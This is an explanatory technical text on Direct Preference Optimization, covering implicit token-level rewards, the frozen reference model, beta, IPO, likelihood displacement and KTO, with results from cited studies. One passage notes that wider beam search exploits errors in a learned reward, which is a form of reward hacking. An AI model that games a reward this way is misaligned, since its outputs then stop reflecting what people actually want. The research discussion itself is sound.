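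### Credit for individual tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the probability of "scatters" in "Light scatters" from 0.25 to 0.5 and leaves the other two tokens unchanged. The log-ratios are 0, 0.69 and 0, so the whole implicit reward comes from "scatters".

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what these token-level terms mean. They treat the choice of each token as a separate decision and give every partial response a value V, which stands for the reward still to come, net of the KL penalty, if the best policy writes the rest. For the best policy,

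β log(π\*(token) / π_ref(token)) = reward for the token + V(after the token) − V(before the token)

In reinforcement learning this quantity is called the advantage. It is the value of a choice minus the value of the position before it. When the advantages are summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus β log Z(x), the value of the prompt alone.

To split the three-response example into two steps, suppose response 1 begins with token A, while responses 2 and 3 begin with token B and differ in their second token. The only actual reward comes at the end. The bare prompt has a value of 1.027. The value after B is log(0.6 × e¹ + 0.4 × e²) = 1.523, because after B the reference model produces response 2 in 60% of cases and response 3 in 40%. Token B's implicit reward is therefore 1.523 − 1.027 = 0.496, which is positive because B leads to the two better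 responses. The implicit reward of the second token is 2 − 1.523 = 0.477 in response 3 and 1 − 1.523 = −0.523 in response 2. The totals are 0.973 for response 3 and −0.027 for response 2, as before.

Labels on whole responses can't show at which token a reward was earned, because giving the whole reward at the end and spreading the same total over the tokens lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. The token-level log-ratios show how the response's prospects changed at each token, which is often more useful for finding a mistake.

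As evidence that trained models learn this, Rafailov and colleagues took a Pythia 2.8B model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries and scored two versions of one summary. The correct version described an offer of 38k for an entry-level job, which they changed to 250k and a management position in the other. The token-level rewards picked out both errors and barely changed elsewhere. The evidence is a handful of examples judged by eye, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger tests. *Se-DPO* (August 2026) gives some reason for caution. The ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward moved closer to its final form as training went on, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end, so which tokens seem to matter most depends on the checkpoint.

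Developers still use the token-level values. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how these values can serve as feedback on single tokens or reasoning steps during reinforcement learning. The appeal is lower labeling cost, since training needs labels only for complete responses, not for each step.

### Does the reward hold up on new data?

In the same summarisation work, Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for the most probable text under a DPO model amounts to searching for text with a high reward under the original objective, KL penalty included. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at every step. Five beams improved the win rate by 10–15%, but with more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate dropped. This is a warning sign because it is the usual pattern when a search exploits errors in a learned reward.

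Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with ordinary reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on each of three preference datasets, and measured how often each gave the chosen response the higher score. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two did about equally well, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, the ordinary reward model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. For example, with Gemma 2B trained on the Anthropic data, both scored 70.8% on held-out pairs from that data, but on the other datasets the implicit reward scored 59.7% and the ordinary reward model scored 64.1%.

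Across all the settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate than the reward model on average and 7% less accurate at worst. But after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Gemma 2B's implicit reward did better than the reward model on two other datasets and on the benchmark RewardBench.

The two kinds of model can share the same starting network, data and loss, so the gap needs another explanation. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace it to how each kind computes its score. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. The implicit reward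 depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and making one token more probable leaves less probability for the rest. Training that makes "Yes" more probable as the first word of an answer may therefore make "Sure" less probable, even though either would do.

One test of this used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. Four hand-written responses expressing agreement served as chosen, and four expressing disagreement served as rejected. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit reward was usually higher for the rejected response when the wording changed.

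Realistic data gave a less extreme and more mixed result. The table shows average accuracy over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
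| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, as the explanation predicts. But after training on chat, it did ten points better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

They also tested other explanations. One was that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained Pythia 1B to tell whether a list of points in a network forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point once. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model couldn't generate a single correct route. Recognising good responses evidently doesn't require being able to generate them, since the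 reward depends only on how much a response's probability has changed. Another possible explanation was the reference model. Removing its term from the implicit reward did not close the gap, so the weakness comes from scoring by token probabilities and not from the comparison with a second model.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026), a benchmark, provides similar evidence. Each of its prompts calls for one of four differently styled responses, such as a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. A reward model from the Tulu 3 family, built on Llama 3.1 8B, chose correctly in 62.7% of pairs. The implicit reward of the family's DPO model chose correctly in 55.4%, not far above chance.

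### Labelling a model's own responses

The implicit reward has worked better for scoring text from the model that defines it. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with models already trained with DPO. They generated 16 responses to each prompt, used the ones with the highest and lowest implicit rewards as a new preference pair, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length, rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for a Zephyr model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 model. Asking the models to grade their own responses in words helped less.

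They also compared labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of the Zephyr model's responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for an outside reward model trained on 555,000 preferences. With so few pairs, the implicit reward's lead over the outside model could be chance, but its lead over the reward model trained on the same data probably isn't.

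This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who ran a similar loop with Gemma 2B. After two rounds, their win rate was 13.9% with an ordinary reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. The prompts may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues used prompts that were in neither reward's training data, while the bootstrapping experiments reused prompts from the original preference data, where an implicit reward doesn't have to generalise as much.

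Without a correction for length, the responses with the highest implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty, which removed nearly all of this difference. They also mixed in preference pairs from the original dataset. When they trained the Zephyr model for a single round on new pairs alone, the penalty raised its length-corrected win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

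### Scoring needs both models

Scoring new responses with the implicit reward requires keeping the reference model after training. Each response needs a log-probability from both the trained model and the reference model, whereas an ordinary reward model scores it in one pass through one network. Reference log-probabilities saved from training can't be used because they cover only the responses in the training dataset. The two models can run one after the other, so they don't have to be in memory together.

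Publishers of a DPO model don't always release its reference model. *Reward Auditor* describes how evaluators then sometimes set π_ref to 1 for every response, which leaves only the trained model's log-probability. This can rank two responses in the opposite order from the implicit reward. For the pair with log-probabilities of −18 and −16, it would favour the rejected response, although the implicit reward correctly favours the chosen one.

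## What the frozen reference does during training

The reference model's two log-probabilities for each preference pair stay fixed throughout training. The gradient of the DPO loss shows which parts of the update depend on them.

### The gradient

Write m for the margin of implicit rewards, r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l), so that the loss on one pair is −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin depends on the model's weights only through the trained model's two log-probabilities, because the reference model's are constants. The chain rule then gives

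∇L = −β × σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) × [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The optimizer steps against the gradient, so the first term in the square bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and the second lowers that of the rejected response. Both terms depend only on the model being trained, and they set the direction of the step for that pair. The reference model affects the gradient only through the factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)), a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

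For the pair in the earlier table, β is 0.1 and the margin of log-probabilities is −5 under the reference model and −2 under the trained model. The implicit rewards therefore differ by 0.3, and the weight is σ(−0.3), or 0.43. If the reference model's margin were +5 instead, the same trained model would have an implicit reward difference of −0.7 and a weight of 0.67. The step for this pair would point in the same direction but be about one and a half times as long. In a batch of many pairs, a different reference model also changes the pairs' relative weights, and therefore the direction of the combined step.

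At the first step, when the two models are identical, every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, whatever the value of β. A first logged loss far from 0.693 therefore suggests that the two models differ, or that the program scores text differently for each.

All pairs start with equal weight because of the reference term. Suppose the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and its log-probability is 50 lower. Without the reference term, the pair would start with a weight of σ(5), or 0.993. If the two responses were swapped, the weight would be 0.007. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities removes these differences, so the length and likelihood of the responses don't affect the starting weights.

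After that, the weight of a pair fades as its margin grows:

| Margin of implicit rewards | Weight | Loss | Margin of log-ratios if β = 0.1 | Margin of log-ratios if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 | −20 | −200 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50 | 500 |

The last two columns show what β does. With β = 0.01, the trained model's log-probabilities must move ten times as far from the reference model's before the push on a pair fades by the same amount. β also multiplies the whole gradient, but Adam and similar optimizers rescale their updates by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of that effect.

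Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the weight can make the model degenerate. This makes sense, because the push on each pair would then never fade. The rejected response's log-probability has no lower limit, so the optimizer could keep lowering it forever to reduce the loss.

### How strong the pull should be

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much the choice of β matters. They started from two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one from the Zephyr project, built on Mistral 7B, and the other Tulu 2 7B, built on Llama 2. They trained each with DPO for up to three epochs on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, and picked checkpoints by their loss on held-out pairs. They scored the models by their length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against GPT-4's answers to about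 800 prompts.

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The best scores came at β = 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the 0.1 that the Zephyr and Tulu 2 developers had used. With 800 prompts, a score near 15 has a standard error of about one point, so the exact best values remain uncertain. The harm from setting β too low is clearer, since halving β from its best value erased Tulu 2's gain, and halving it again produced a model whose output had broken down.

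Reward accuracy hardly depends on β, staying between 72% and 78% in all ten runs. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response is more probable, rises steadily as β falls, because the trained model can then move far enough to reverse the reference model's ranking. It is highest at β = 0.005, where the Tulu 2 model can no longer write usable text.

To find out what goes wrong at low β, Liu and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of individual tokens before and after DPO. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, but a small group changed enormously, and this group grew as β fell. Among frequent tokens in the Mistral runs, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, and it lost more at lower β, so the models wrote longer answers. A token with a log-ratio of −10 has become about 22,000 times less likely. The DPO loss includes only the total log-ratio for each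 response, which can be ordinary even when a few tokens have extreme values.

### Removing the reference model, or replacing it with a stronger one

Liu and colleagues also changed the reference term itself. In one variant they deleted it, so that the loss compared only the trained model's own log-probabilities. They proved that this amounts to maximising the reward plus β times the entropy of the trained model's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. In another variant they kept a reference term but used the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt. They tuned β separately for each and trained the Mistral model:

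| Reference term | Best β | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| SFT model with the prompt (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| SFT model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |
| None | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |

Training with any of the three losses improved on the SFT model, so the reference term isn't essential for learning from the pairs. Including it made the responses better and much shorter. The gap in the end marker's log-probability between chosen and rejected responses was larger after standard DPO than after training without the reference term, even though training without it gave the marker more extreme log-probabilities overall.

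With no reference term, the best β is 100, which is surprisingly large compared with 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large β prevents degeneration by keeping the entropy high. A related explanation is that with β = 100, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.007 once the chosen response's log-probability is just 0.05 above the rejected one's. Training therefore almost stops widening the gap as soon as the pair is in the right order.

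This comparison used a plain loss with the reference term removed, whereas published reference-free methods add other safeguards. One of them, ORPO, had scored better than Zephyr, but Liu and colleagues point out that Zephyr was trained using DPO with β = 0.1. Under comparable conditions, ORPO scored 14.7, compared with 13.4 for Zephyr and 16.25 for DPO with a well-chosen β. A fair test of a reference-free method therefore needs a DPO baseline with a tuned β.

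The reference model is usually the SFT model that DPO is meant to improve, so staying near it may limit the gain. Some methods update the reference model during training for this reason. Liu and colleagues instead tried two stronger models as fixed references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (which scores 20.55 on the same benchmark) and Llama 3 70B Instruct (34.40). The table shows the best score across the values of β they tried.

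| Trained model | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model helped when it came from the same family as the trained model. Mistral gained four points from the Mistral reference, while Tulu 2 gained less than a point from the Llama 3 reference. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 ended below its score before DPO, and it degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two models must be compatible, perhaps through similar architectures or pre-training data, and call for better ways to measure similarity. Four combinations are weak evidence for this conclusion. Sharing a tokenizer doesn't seem necessary. Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split text into different tokens, but the loss uses only each model's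 total log-probability for the response.

With a suitable stronger reference, the best β rose to 1. The log-ratios then no longer start at zero. If the stronger model favours the chosen response by a wider margin than the smaller model does, the pair starts with a weight above 0.5, and training pushes the smaller model at least towards that wider margin. Some of Mistral's gain may therefore come from imitating the stronger model and not from the preference labels. Mistral's final score of 20.25 is just below the reference model's 20.55, and it still reached 18.74 at β = 10.

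### Whether the reference keeps the trained model close

People often describe the reference model as an anchor that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. This description fits PPO, which applies a KL penalty to the trained model's own samples. DPO doesn't sample from the model during training, and its loss has no KL term. The description can still apply to DPO because its loss has the same solution as the KL-penalised problem. But this holds only if training reaches that solution, the preference labels are uncertain enough to keep the solution a finite distance from the reference model, and the data cover the responses the model might give.

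The gradient has no term that points back towards the reference model. When the margin on a pair has grown too large, only a pair that pushes the other way can reduce it through the loss. In the three-response example, the correct margin between responses 3 and 1 is 2. At a margin of 3, the majority labels have a combined weight of 0.881 × σ(−3), or 0.042, and the minority labels have 0.119 × σ(3), or 0.113, so the margin shrinks, whereas without the minority labels it would keep growing.

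If the reward is bounded, the KL-penalised objective limits how far its best policy can move from the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so a policy that scores higher on the objective can't have a penalty larger than its advantage in reward. If rewards lie between −R and R, this advantage is at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β, which is 20 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this bound for RLHF and show that DPO has no equivalent, because nothing limits the implicit reward of a response that is not in the dataset.

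One experiment trained Pythia models with DPO for one epoch on the TL;DR summarisation data, using LoRA adapters and summaries of at most 53 tokens. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 45 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. That is at least 0.8 and 1.3 per token, which is a long way to move in one epoch. HyPO, a hybrid method that adds a penalty on fresh samples from the trained model, reduced the divergences to 27 and 49 and raised the win rate by 4 to 6 points. So the models could have stayed closer to the reference without losing quality, but the reference term in the DPO loss did not keep them there.

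### Labels that look certain

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that β stops keeping the policy close to the reference model when preferences are certain. Suppose labellers always prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins with probability 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. The best policy then gives B zero probability for every value of β, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite.

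People seldom all prefer the same response, but datasets make it look as if they do. If 80% of people would choose A and the dataset holds only one label, A, it leaves out the preference of the other 20%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each pair: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. They ran DPO for 18,000 steps, ten times for each value of β. Every run ended with nearly all the probability on A, however large β was. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins a comparison towards zero. They think this case is more common in practice, because many responses in a small dataset will appear only once.

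According to that analysis, RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. Developers regularise reward models, so the fitted rewards stay finite even when every label favours the same response. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The reward that DPO implicitly maximises is the log-odds of winning a comparison. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a 99% chance of winning to 99.9% adds 2.3 to them, more than the 2.2 gained by going from 50% to 90%. IPO maximises the chance of winning itself, which can't exceed 1, minus the same KL penalty. With β for the penalty coefficient, the resulting loss on a pair is

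L_IPO = ( log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

The IPO loss is zero when the margin of log-ratios equals 1/(2β), which is 5 for β = 0.1 and 50 for β = 0.01. Past that point the gradient changes sign and reduces the margin, whereas the DPO gradient from a single pair never does. In their work on ranking accuracy, Chen and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that the target margin of log-probabilities is the reference model's own margin plus this constant. The reference model therefore determines the target for every pair, but a pair it ranks wrongly by more than the constant is still ranked wrongly at the target.

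If the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of one half each, and labellers always prefer A, DPO pushes the probability of A towards 100% for any β. IPO gives A a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% for β = 10, 62% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 0.1. So in IPO, β still controls how far the trained model moves from the reference model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems, and later results with language models are mixed. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 31.7% after IPO. But when they trained two smaller models on one part of RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark, and tested them on another, DPO improved accuracy more than IPO did.

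How much the problem matters for DPO in practice depends on when training stops. A run of one to three epochs doesn't reach the infinite margin. A shorter run or a lower learning rate leaves the trained model closer to its starting point, so part of the effect that people credit to the reference model comes from the developer's choice of when to stop. β still matters over such short runs, as the differences between runs in the β sweep by Liu and colleagues show.

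### Responses missing from the data

A preference dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt, and the DPO loss doesn't directly constrain any others. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of almost one half each and a third response, C, a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A and B are equally good, and the dataset compares only those two. If the trained model gives A and B 25% each and C 50%, the log-ratios of A and B are both −0.69, so their margin is 0, as it should be. The loss is at its minimum, just as it was before training. But half of the trained model's responses are now C, which the reference model would almost never give, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 22.

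Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, in which infinitely many policies minimise the loss. IPO's fixed target doesn't prevent this, because it too applies only to responses in the data.

Song and colleagues turn the example into a general result. They suppose that the reference model gives response C zero probability and that DPO has learned the rewards accurately on average over the reference model's responses. Some policy that meets these conditions still has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Ruling out such policies requires global coverage, which means that π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most some constant for every response and every policy the model could reach. DPO then falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to that constant times √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward. RLHF needs such a bound only for policies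 within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because its KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that limit.

For a language model, C is finite but enormous. If the reference model gives a 200-token response a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and some policy could always produce that response, C is more than 10⁶⁰. A guarantee with such a large factor is useless, so this theory can't explain why DPO usually works, though it doesn't imply that DPO will fail. Gopalan and colleagues object that Song and colleagues show that a bad policy fits the data, not that DPO training would reach it. Training starts at the reference model and moves only in directions given by the pairs, and in the example with A, B and C, it would not move at all on average.

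Gopalan and colleagues also argue that global coverage isn't enough. In their three-response example, where DPO lowered the average reward, the reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so C is only 3. This result is compatible with the guarantee by Song and colleagues, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on average. That assumption fails in the example because the policy has only one adjustable number, and no value of it fits all three rewards.

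The outcome there depends on the balance of the data. With comparisons only between A and B instead of A and C, DPO moves the adjustable number to −0.05 instead of 0.1, and the average reward rises instead of falling. Because β is 10, both changes are small and the trained model stays very close to the reference model. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward could not have ended below the reference model's average reward.

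To correct this, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty in their loss, AuxDPO, discourages changes to these numbers that would affect the policy RLHF reaches, so the numbers account for the part of the rewards that the model can't represent. In the MMLU-Pro test above, AuxDPO reached 39.3%, compared with 27.1% for DPO. DPO also left the model worse than before training in several subjects. Its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4% and 34.5%. These large gains come from one research group, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they suggest that limited flexibility does real harm in DPO and that the choice of comparisons matters as much as the reference model's influence.

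### When both responses lose probability

The DPO loss falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses grows, and this gap can grow while both responses become less likely. When the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss, Razin, Malladi and colleagues call it likelihood displacement (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024). They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

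In their simplest experiments, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt, and each response was a single token. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to an average low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. When the pair was "Yes" and "No", the probability in Llama 3 8B went mainly to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

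A made-up model with a single internal number shows how this can happen. Suppose raising the number by 1 adds 1 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from the score of "No" and subtracts 2 from the score of "Never", and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" raises the number, because that lowers the score of "Never" more than the score of "No". If the model starts with 10% "Yes", 60% "No" and 30% "Never", raising the number by 1 gives 51% "Yes", 41% "No" and 8% "Never". The loss has fallen, because "No" is now 5.4 times as likely as "Never", up from twice, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

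Razin and colleagues generalise this case to language models, which have thousands of such internal numbers. Displacement is worse when the chosen and rejected responses have similar internal representations, because what they share cancels in the gradient and only their difference remains. The reference model can't prevent this because displacement comes from the direction of the training step, and the reference changes only the size of the step for each pair.

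Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, the researchers sampled two responses from the model and labelled a refusal as better than an answer. A separate reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the share of training prompts refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts.

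The training data was meant only to teach refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary uses. The danger is greatest when the two responses are nearly the same and a response with the opposite meaning would be harmful.

Song and colleagues argue that a fall in both probabilities can be desirable. If neither response in a pair is very good, an ideal model would produce both less often and something better instead. They describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the dataset compares only the first two and labellers prefer the second. Training shifts the model from the first feature towards the second. If the three responses start with equal probability, a step of size 1 along the difference between the features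 of the compared responses changes the probabilities to 19%, 31% and 51%. The chosen response lost probability, and the third response, which wasn't in the data, gained the most. If the third response is the best, DPO has generalised correctly. The arithmetic has the same form as for "No" and "Never", so the training loss doesn't show whether the result is good or bad, and a developer has to look at what the trained model writes.

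### Adding a likelihood term or new responses

One common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

Here λ sets the strength of the added term. The term pushes up the probability of the chosen response just as strongly when the margin is large, which counters displacement. In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the fall in refusals. However, it raises the probability of only the chosen responses and doesn't limit the KL divergence for the rest.

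Razin and colleagues got better results by selecting which pairs to train on. To score each pair, they summed the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. On UltraFeedback, subsets of 512 pairs with higher scores always produced larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was not a useful predictor. In the safety experiment, training on just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again.

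*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a third response to each pair, which the reference model generates by always picking the most likely next token. The loss lowers this response's probability whenever the trained model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma 2 9B. The penalty is designed to move the model away from the reference model's most likely answers, so staying close was apparently not an advantage on these prompts. The tests covered only one benchmark, and Sun notes that some of the reference model's answers may be good ones that training should preserve.

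Fresh samples from the trained model address the missing responses more directly. If probability has moved to a response outside the original data, that response will appear in new samples, where a judge can compare it with others. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure that alternates between sampling pairs from the current model, labelling them and minimising the DPO loss on them. The reference model in the loss stays fixed throughout, and only the source of the responses changes.

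The argument is that each round improves the data for the next. A large enough first batch brings the model close enough to the best policy, π\*, that its own samples cover the important responses better. The next batch then gives a more accurate estimate, which brings the model closer still. To come within an error ε of the best policy, this procedure needs a number of labels proportional to C log(1/ε), where C measures how poorly the first model's responses cover those of the best policy. Any method limited to samples from the first model needs a number proportional to C/ε² in the worst case. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.1 takes 2.3C labels with fresh samples and 100C without them.

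The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simplified class of policies that includes the best one, and a judge whose labels follow the true preferences. Kim and colleagues also report experiments in which DPO with fresh samples beat the offline version and kept improving from round to round. Real judges make errors, though, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI judge's labels can lead to overfitting or degeneration. Sampling only once from the starting model isn't enough either. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues took the pairs from the same models they then trained, but they drew no new samples during training, so no label counted against the harmful answers as those answers became more likely.

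## Other losses and other choices of reference model

DPO's loss and its reference model can be changed independently. The loss turns log-ratios into a number to minimise, and the reference model supplies the baseline for those log-ratios. IPO changes only the loss, while Liu and colleagues kept the loss and used stronger models as fixed references. Several other methods also change one or the other, and some need more from the reference model than one log-probability per response.

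### KTO: single responses labelled good or bad

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from ratings of single answers, such as a chatbot user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than from comparisons between answers. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

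A single response has no partner to subtract, so the loss needs another way to tell whether its log-ratio is high or low. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare it with a number z₀, the reference point. If r is the log-ratio of a response, without the factor β, the loss is the average over the dataset of

λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a good response

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a bad response

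where λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable responses count.

Ideally z₀ would be the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the trained model's own responses. Sampling those responses during training would be slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of m examples, matches each prompt with the next example's response, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

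z₀ ≈ max(0, (1/m) Σ log(π_θ(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i)))

The last prompt is paired with the first response, and no gradient flows through z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched responses because people often chose those as especially good or bad examples, so their log-ratios are unusually large. They accept that the estimate is biased.

With β = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1, every response starts with a loss of 0.5, because every log-ratio is 0 and so is z₀. If a good response later has a log-ratio of 8 and z₀ is 3, its loss is 1 − σ(0.5), or 0.378. The loss would be the same if the log-ratio and z₀ were both 5 higher, so making unrelated text more likely along with the good response does not lower the loss.

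KTO therefore needs one reference log-probability for each labelled response, as DPO does, and another for each mismatched pair. The mismatched pairs require an extra forward pass. Developers can skip this pass and set z₀ to 0 if the reference model has already had SFT on the good responses, because the estimate of z₀ would quickly approach zero.

By default λ_D and λ_U are both 1, which treats gains and losses alike. When the labels are unbalanced, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the two weights so that the good responses have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad ones, that means λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. People usually have the opposite bias. The median person in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The likely reason for favouring gains here is that most benchmarks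 reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, more weight on the bad responses may work better.

KTO also differs from DPO in which examples it learns from most. It weights each response's gradient in proportion to σ(u) × σ(−u), where u = β(r − z₀). This product peaks at 0.25 when u = 0 and falls to 0.007 at u = ±5. DPO's weight approaches zero only when the pair is in the right order, and a pair with a margin of −5 has a weight of 0.993. KTO therefore nearly ignores responses that the trained model gets badly wrong, which helps if the labels are mistaken but can also make it ignore correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn.

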